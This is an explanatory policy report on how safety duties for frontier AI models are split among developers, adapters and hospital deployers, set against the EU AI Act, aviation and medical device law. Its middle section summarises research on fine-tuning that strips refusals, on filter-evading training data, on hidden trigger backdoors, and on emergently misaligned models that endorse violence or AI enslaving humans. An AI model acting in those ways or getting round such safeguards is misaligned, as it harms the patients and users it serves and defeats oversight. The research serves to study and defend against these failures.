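# Dividing safety obligations between frontier model developers and downstream deployers

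## Who makes, adapts and runs a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is trained on very large amounts of data and can do many unrelated kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing code and summarising contracts. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Few companies can afford to train one, but many build products on them, which hospitals, banks and public offices then run. When a product does harm, the cause may lie in the original training, in a later change by another company, or in how the last organisation used it, and usually no single company can inspect all three. The law therefore has to settle which organisation owes which safety duty. The European Union's AI Act sets out one way to divide these duties. Aviation and medical device law contain older ones, because airlines and hospitals have long run products that one company designed and another altered.

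### The three roles

The developer is the company that trains the original model and releases it or sells access to it. The adapter changes that model or builds it into a product. The deployer is the organisation that runs the finished product, as an airline operates an aircraft. "Upstream" means nearer to the original training, and "downstream" means nearer to the final use.

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a frontier model to sort patients' messages to a hospital by urgency. Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on several thousand old messages that nurses have labelled "now", "today" or "this week". The hospital runs the result on its patient website. One evening a patient writes that her arm feels heavy and she can't stop sweating, and the software labels her message "this week". The original model may be poor at recognising how lay people describe a heart attack,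 or the nurses' labelled messages may have included very few like hers. The hospital may also have stopped having someone skim the less urgent messages every evening when the software arrived.

Other writers divide the chain differently. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software trade association BSA, calls the middle company an integrator. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the middle into fine-tuners, who train a model further, and integrators, who embed it in an application and decide what the application is for. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, by fine-tuning or other means.

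The AI Act's two main terms for this chain are "provider" and "deployer". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. In the hospital example, the developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the system. BSA compares the model to an engine and the system to the car around it.

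One company can hold several roles. BSA's example is a security firm that writes software to monitor network traffic and runs it on its own network. A hospital whose IT department fine-tunes a downloaded model is both adapter and deployer. Supply chains can also branch. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a company that sells hospitals a tool for finding lung cancer on X-rays. The company bought a speech recognition model from another supplier so that doctors can dictate comments into the report.

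### Five ways of adapting a model

Where the model runs mostly determines what the developer can still see and control after the sale. With a hosted model, the adapter's software sends text over the internet and gets an answer back. The weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's answers, stay on machines owned by the developer or a cloud company it works with.

The lightest adaptation is a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the adapter's software places before every message. The software company might write only a page on what counts as urgent. The prompt reaches the host's servers with each request, so a developer that runs its own service can log it, screen it and refuse to answer. A product setting determines how long the developer keeps these records. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes an interface that stores the model's responses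 for 30 days by default.

An adapter can also connect the model to documents and tools. Its software looks up relevant passages, say from the hospital's triage protocol, and adds them to the text the model receives. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, such as "book an appointment", and the software carries it out. The developer can see whatever passes into and out of the model. It can't see the rest of the patient's record, or whether the booking went through, unless the software sends that information to the model.

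Scaffolding is the broader term for software around a model that gives it tools, memory or instructions without changing its weights. A scaffold might call the model five times on one message, compare the answers and send disagreements to a nurse. The model's developer receives five requests that may look unrelated, or fewer if some calls go to a rival's model. It can refuse a request or close an account, but it does not control the logic that turns answers into actions.

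Contracts can expand or limit each party's role. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, began selling access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, it told customers that Anthropic had put the model in a category with extra data retention, safety review and access policies wherever it is offered. The developer's conditions therefore apply even to customers who buy access through a reseller. In the same announcement, AWS promised an arrangement that lets eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control, which a hospital sending patient details in every request has good reason to want.

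Fine-tuning goes further than any of these because it changes the weights, and it can weaken a model's safeguards even when the adapter means no harm. When fine-tuning is done through a developer's own service, the adapter uploads examples and the developer trains the model. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The adapter gets an identifier for calling the new model but never holds the weights. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks its deployment if too many answers in a category fail.

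So the developer has the training data, the altered model and the later requests, but still may not know whether the product is safe for its purpose. None of the 13 categories measures whether a model ranks chest pain above a repeat prescription. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their own use. A cloud company may do the checking instead. Microsoft automatically screens training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content, including self-harm, above a set severity. Because some patients write about self-harm, such a filter could keep a medical adapter from training on the messages it most needs to sort correctly.

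The developer can also withdraw the adapted model. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down when their base model does. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, so any company with a message sorter built on GPT-4.1 had three months to find and test a replacement. Other developers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026.

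The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, loses most of these controls. The adapter can train the model on its own machines or rent someone else's. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Meta's Llama 3.1 and offers a choice between training all the weights and a cheaper method that adjusts only some of them. The original developer may never see the training data or any requests, and it can't repair or recall copies that others hold. Its remaining controls are the licence terms and any safeguards it built into the model before release, though the adapter's training may remove those safeguards.

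The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, takes account of this difference in one narrow field. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack adequate safeguards against this use. Its preamble suggests that providers who keep effective control, such as through a web platform, could track and report misuse. It also has authorities consider how a provider released its system, including as open source, when they judge which corrective measures are reasonable.

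BSA argues that developers generally lack information about how other companies deploy their tools. This is true when companies download the model's weights, but it is overstated for hosted models, where the developer may have the prompts and answers. Even then, the developer doesn't know the setting in which the model is used. If a clinic uses the model to sort patient messages, for example, the developer doesn't know whether a nurse reads the less urgent messages, how long they wait, or what happened to the patient. A company that adapts a model knows its own changes but often knows little about the original training. Williams and colleagues argue that upstream companies are unlikely to foresee every modification, and that downstream companies may not know enough about the underlying model to find the risks in their own changes.

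### Six duties

"Responsibility for safety" is too coarse a thing to hand to one company. It breaks up into at least six duties, which can go to different companies:

- Design: showing that the original model is safe enough to release.
- Information: telling the next company what it needs to know, such as the model's test results and known weaknesses.
- Modification: controlling who may change the product, and showing that the changed version is still safe. In the example, someone has to test the message sorter on messages like the one about the heavy arm.
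- Operation: running the product for its intended use, with trained staff and a person who can overrule it.
- Reporting and correction: passing word of faults to whoever can fix them, and getting the fix to everyone affected. Brown stresses that problems have to travel back up the chain, because the company that first notices a fault often can't repair it.
- Compensation: paying the person who came to harm.

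Aviation law assigns separate duties to the companies that design, modify and operate an aircraft. The company that designs an airliner must show the regulator that the design meets airworthiness standards. It then receives a type certificate and must supply maintenance instructions and a flight manual. Another company that wants to make a major change to the design needs a supplemental type certificate and must show that the change meets the standards. The airline holds a separate operating certificate, and US rules make it primarily responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy. Certificate holders and airlines both report defects, and the regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, an order that operators must obey before they fly the aircraft again or by a set date. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline liable to injured passengers on international flights but lets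 it recover the money from others, including the manufacturer.

Medical device law puts more responsibility on the manufacturer. In the United States, the maker of a device that carries more than a low risk generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker also writes the labelling, which states the intended use. A company whose later work significantly changes the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use becomes a remanufacturer and takes on a manufacturer's duties. The FDA has much less control over how devices are used than the aviation regulator has over how aircraft are operated, because it does not license hospitals or govern how doctors practise. Hospitals do have to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused.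 They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which investigates and carries out most recalls. No general device statute sets out who compensates an injured patient, so courts decide this through product liability claims against makers and malpractice claims against hospitals and doctors.

### The AI Act's layers and dates

The AI Act has separate rules for models, systems and deployers. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested the model and give information to the companies that build on it. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, must also assess and reduce that risk. Most of the system-level obligations apply to high-risk systems. Their providers need risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system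 meets the requirements. Deployers of high-risk systems, as Teichmann sets out, must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if the system poses a risk.

A system can become high-risk by two routes. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including medical device law. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. The message sorter could qualify by either route. It handles ordinary messages, a few of which turn out to be emergencies, and software that ranks patients by medical need may well be a medical device. The European Commission has been drafting guidance on which systems are high-risk, and RAPS's *EU Commission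 drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* mentions a passage on emergency triage. If a system qualifies by both routes, the amended Act requires its provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product law.

The route matters for timing, because the July 2026 amendment moved the dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the timetable as it now stands.

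| Rules | Whom they bind | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Providers of models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | Providers and deployers of systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | Providers and deployers of systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. As a result, in December 2026 the Act's heavier duties bind only the developer. The software company and the hospital face lighter general rules, such as helping their staff understand AI, along with any duties they already have under medical device law.

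They will also answer to different authorities. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under the amendment, the Commission also has sole charge of systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, with some exceptions. If the three organisations are unrelated, national authorities supervise the adapter and the deployer.

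According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An adapter doesn't fully control when such a modification happens. If the developer retires the model that the message sorter uses, the software company has to rebuild the sorter on another, which would very probably count as a significant change of design.

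## What adaptation does to a model's safety

Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and tests how reliably it does so. The results apply only to the model the developer tested. A deployer that trains the model further can accidentally weaken its refusals, and one that gives it new knowledge or tools can enable it to do things the developer never tested. Researchers have measured weakened refusals many times since 2023, but they have measured added abilities much less.

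### Weakened refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's service. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 instructions that break OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that got the worst grade. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

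| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each training set came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, so the price would not have deterred anyone. The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more for dividing duties, because a company that trains on everyday instructions has no reason to suspect that its model now answers requests it used to refuse. The company will find out only if it tests for this.

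Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters on harmless data from up to five fields, including medicine and law. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than their originals. The drop varied a lot, and training on code hardly changed one model, so *SafeTune* recommends measuring every version a company deploys. In a test for *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B only on medical exam questions lowered its refusal rate to between 62% and 67%.

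Medical models are the closest match to the hospital's message sorter, and the safety results for them conflict. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 questions about topics such as overdoses and covert poisoning, which a safe model should refuse or answer with great caution. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a version that another team had adapted for medicine, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while a different medical version of Llama 3.1 8B did so for 4.8%. A hospital that knows only that a product runs on "Llama, fine-tuned for medicine" therefore knows very little about its safety.

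UltraMedical did well in a different test. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the 14, including the UltraMedical models, broke medical ethics rules less often than their counterparts, which is about what chance would produce. UltraMedical's different results on the two tests are not very surprising, since explaining poisons and obeying harmful orders on a ward are different failures. But an adapter free to choose its own safety test could make the same product look either dangerous or improved.

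### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave without being asked to, as well as weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were malicious, including some that recommended violence or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning. The researchers call this spread of misbehavior from a narrow task to unrelated questions emergent misalignment.

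Betley and colleagues narrowed down the cause with control experiments. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the request explained that the user wanted it, for example for teaching. They therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as the coding habit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) adds a reason why the misbehaviour spreads to other subjects. General misbehaviour fits the training data better than misbehaviour confined to one subject, so training tends to settle on it.

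The effect also appears outside code. Betley and colleagues report that another team got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. They found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. If triage labels behave at all like code, a few mistakes by tired nurses wouldn't make the hospital's sorter malicious, though they could still make it sort badly.

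Models with emergent misalignment usually went on refusing openly harmful requests. A check that only counts refusals could therefore pass them.

Later studies have reproduced the finding, with qualifications. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original team found a rate of 6% on its 48 pre-registered questions, compared with 20% on the eight selected ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

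The broadest comparison, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers eight open-weight models and 13 training sets. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or discrimination, it measures how much of the remaining room for deterioration the training used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards would score 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. Averaged over all behaviours and training sets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B down to 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, the two newest models in the group. Those low averages suggest progress, although Gemma still shifted by 0.425 in deception. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

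Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The findings may be compatible, since the largest model in the Domingues comparison had 70 billion parameters. Either way, someone adapting a model can't tell from its name or size whether their training data will cause the problem.

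Stopping training sooner may prevent emergent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw it, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill they were teaching. Betley and colleagues are doubtful, because in their runs on a 32-billion-parameter model the coding skill was still improving after misalignment had begun to grow. Stopping early also seems harder to rely on with medical data, where it prevented a spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

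Stopping early also requires someone to save and test intermediate versions of the model. Anyone adapting an open-weight model can do this on their own machines. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

### New abilities

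An adapter can also add risk by making the model better. Williams and colleagues describe legitimate improvements that someone could also use to cause harm, citing research on models that learned to use tools or a web browser. Adding tools uses no training compute, so a legal threshold based only on training compute won't reflect the change.

Fine-tuning can make harmful answers more useful. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave concrete, step-by-step guidance for doing harm 1.5% of the time, while UltraMedical, a fine-tuned version, did so 47.5% of the time. This rate is an imperfect measure of ability, because a model that refuses less will give more guidance of every kind, including guidance the original model was already able to give.

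A model with tools can take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers. Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models on a simulated robot with 11 skills, such as moving to a place and picking up an object. The average rate of ethical violations was 54.4%, with a median of 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. All 17 Llama models exceeded 60%, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had given unsafe written answers to few of Li and colleagues' questions. The two tests use different requests, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, but it is still a good reason not to rely on conversation tests for a model that can act.

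Neither experiment measures how far an adapter could raise a frontier model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. The case for regulating added capability therefore rests more on argument than the case for regulating weakened safeguards. But the argument is fairly strong, because a developer can't test a model with tools that an adapter hasn't built yet. If the software company lets its message sorter cancel appointments, it creates a way to harm patients that no test of the model alone covers.

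### Screening, re-testing and tamper resistance

The host of a fine-tuning service can screen the data before training, which works best against crude attacks. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful instructions through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged 17. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But the researchers wrote ten examples with no harmful content that passed every filter they tried, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

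Harmless data is even harder to screen because it contains nothing for a filter to find. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which training on just 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still misalign another model.

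Mixing examples of proper refusals into the training data restores only part of the safety a model loses in fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Doubling the number of safety examples brought no further improvement.

The remaining option is to test the model again after fine-tuning, which hosts of fine-tuning services already do to some extent. This is the most direct check because it examines the model people will use, but the results can be unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) found surprising variation in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A regulator that accepts a single passing score may therefore be relying on a chance result.

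A test can also miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test questions, but to 63.3% when the question included a hidden trigger phrase. That was a deliberate attack, but well-meant attempts to fix a model can also leave hidden misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that three methods companies use against emergent misalignment reduced it, but that some remained and appeared in response to particular prompts, including entirely harmless ones.

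The choice of questions matters too. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on the eight questions Betley and colleagues used. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad behaviour. An overall score could therefore hide the fault that matters for a given product.

Companies can put a separate filter around the finished model, but filters also block some harmless requests. Meta's Llama Guard caught 98.6% of the harmful medical questions that Li and colleagues gave it, but it also blocked 7.4% of harmless clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions but caught 46% of the harmful ones. If Llama Guard's error rate carried over to patients' messages, a hospital that receives 500 legitimate messages a day would have 37 of them blocked. Someone would have to read those promptly,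 because a message about an overdose is likely to be both blocked and urgent.

With an open-weight model, the developer can't impose any of these checks on an adapter that trains its own copy. It can try to train the original so that later training can't easily undo the safeguards. Qi and colleagues pointed to early results of this kind in smaller models. They thought the approach was promising for language models but warned that it couldn't completely prevent people from getting around the safeguards.

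Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed in the tests by Domingues and colleagues. They suggest this was because their fine-tuning method adjusted only some parts of the model's unusual architecture, rather than because the model resists tampering. Someone who trains all the weights may get a very different result. On this evidence, no developer could promise that its safeguards will survive once others can retrain the model.

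### Who can know what

The developer knows how it trained the original model and which tests it ran, and on a hosted service it can also examine the model's internal activity. That access may help it predict the effects of adaptation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's internal response to a question could help predict how well aligned its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. Still, the developer can't vouch for versions of its model that others adapt. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no test based only on a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after further training. The paper demonstrated this in practice using models deliberately built with hidden faults, so it doesn't show that such faults are common.

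The adapter knows the new training data and what the product is for, but it may start from a model that another company has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that have to decide whether to use, block or repair such a model without a full account of how the supplier trained it. The deployer may know nothing about the training, but it sees what real users type and what happens to them afterwards.

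In the hospital example, the software's purpose determines which of these findings matter. As long as it can only output "now", "today" or "this week", weakened refusals are a minor concern, because it can't tell a patient how to take an overdose. It mainly needs to rank messages correctly. If the company later lets the same model write replies to patients, its refusals become much more important. A rule that requires new tests only after fine-tuning would miss this change, because the weights stay the same.

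The software company is best placed to test the ranking before launch. It can keep some of the nurses' labelled messages out of the training data and check whether the sorter agrees with the nurses on them. It can also count how many messages describe a heart attack without the words "chest pain", as patients often do. If there are only three in several thousand, a high overall score is weak evidence that the sorter will correctly rank a message like the one from the woman with the heavy arm.

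After launch, only the hospital can discover that the woman whose message the software marked "this week" arrived by ambulance that night, and only if someone connects the message to her admission record. The hospital then needs to tell the software company, which can run her message through both the original model and its own fine-tuned version with the same instructions. If the original marks it "now" and the fine-tuned version marks it "this week", the company's training is the likely cause. If both mark it "this week", the problem was probably already in the original model or lies in the instructions. The company can't make this comparison without the original model, which the developer may already have retired if it ran on a hosted service.

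## Who must show that the original product is safe

Aviation and medical device law require the original manufacturer to show a regulator that its product is safe before the first sale, and the regulator can refuse approval. AI law mostly lets the developer test its own model and publish or file the results, then holds it accountable for them later.

### How an aircraft design earns its certificate

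A US manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which first sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. For an airliner, these are mostly the airworthiness standards in force on the day of the application. If the design has a feature nobody foresaw when writing the standards, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

Many of the standards contain a number. The structure must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the highest load expected in service. A full cabin must empty within 90 seconds through no more than half of the exits. No single fault may cause a system failure that would destroy the aircraft, and any such failure must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

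The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, ground test, flight test or inspection. It builds test aircraft, and inspectors check that they match the drawings, because test results for a part that doesn't match wouldn't apply to the design. The company runs the tests and submits its reports. FAA engineers review the findings they consider most critical, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft themselves.

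The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf while the company continues to pay them. The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and an international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge it independently. In 2020 Congress restricted what the FAA may delegate and barred companies from pressuring these employees.

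The resulting type certificate covers one design within written limits, such as maximum weight, altitude range, minimum crew and whether the aircraft may fly in icing conditions. It applies only to the design, so each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

### Approval and clearance of medical devices

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without a review. Many class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need 510(k) clearance. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval.

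To get premarket approval, the maker must give the FDA scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, normally including a clinical trial. The FDA reviews the data, inspects the factory and may ask a panel of outside experts for advice. Legally, the probable health benefits must outweigh the probable risks when people use the device for its intended purpose and with its directions and warnings. A heart valve can pass even though some patients will die in surgery, because the alternative is worse for the patients who need it.

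A 510(k) requires less evidence. The maker picks a device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. The maker must also show that the technology is the same, or that any differences raise no new kind of safety question and leave the new device at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most submissions include no clinical trial. The process is quick, but it carries over any flaws in the predicate. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that clearance generally doesn't establish that a device is safe, since regulators had never properly tested many of the predicates.

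If the software company sold its message sorter to American hospitals as a medical device, it might describe the intended use as "ranking patients' written messages by urgency for review by a nurse". It would look for earlier triage software to use as the predicate and test the sorter on labelled messages. Clearance would cover only that use. A version that wrote replies to patients, or ranked messages that no nurse would read, would need its own justification.

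### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk from a model's development, release and use. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The article doesn't set a single numerical pass mark.

More detail is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that stays out has to show some other adequate way of complying. A signatory works through roughly these steps:

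- It writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk in measurable terms, usually as things the model can do, and says which levels it will accept.
- It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people.
- It tests the model for each risk, generally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
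- It compares the results with its own acceptance levels, leaving a safety margin, and releases the model only if the risks are acceptable.
- It sends the AI Office a report that explains this decision.

This resembles certification in form, but the developer chooses the pass mark. It is roughly as if Boeing decided how many seconds an evacuation could take, explained why, and then tested itself against that limit. The Code also has a counterpart to the 510(k). If a new model is similar to one that has already been through the full process, and scores no worse on simple tests of dangerous ability, the developer can do less. As with the 510(k), a fault in the earlier model can carry over to later ones, and each generation of models differs from the last by more than most infusion pumps do.

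The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. It intervenes afterwards, and has had the powers to do so only since 2 August 2026. According to AI Tech Connect, these powers include demanding documents and evaluating a model itself or through third parties. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

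The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

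The Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An adapter can complain about the developer whose model it uses, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the adapter's views before dropping the case.

On paper, the AI Office's powers go beyond those the FAA usually exercises over a manufacturer's test programme. But the FAA uses its powers on every new design, while the AI Office chooses which cases to pursue.

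### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumption threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use and how they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. That description is fair, but enforcing each company's own promises limits what the law can achieve, because a developer with a lax framework can comply by following it.

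New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must state the model's intended uses, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes. New York doesn't approve models, so although this statement resembles device labelling, it doesn't limit any approval to those uses.

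Neither law imposes a design duty on downstream companies. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that RAISE does not regulate deployers as a separate class. A company that adapts a model would be covered only if it trained a frontier model of its own. Illinois lawmakers went further than both states in 2026 with SB 315, which, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, requires independent audits.

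### Bills before Congress

No federal statute yet requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe. President Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration in effect already requires approval before release, and that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

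They count three serious bills as of 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the closest of the three to type certification, would require a licence before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three House members. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has just revised, is the least prescriptive. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

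The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, which is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Its original July text scales the developer's duties to its size, measured by revenue and spending over three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties before and after release |
|---|---|---|
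| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework and yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

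A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on hospital messages fits none of the table's rows. The July text is less clear about a company that does heavy further training on another developer's frontier model, because the compute total includes both the original run and later training. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill leaves states free to regulate deployers and users according to how they use AI. Under the July version, the federal government would therefore have taken over most regulation of catastrophic risks from developers, while states kept the power to regulate use.

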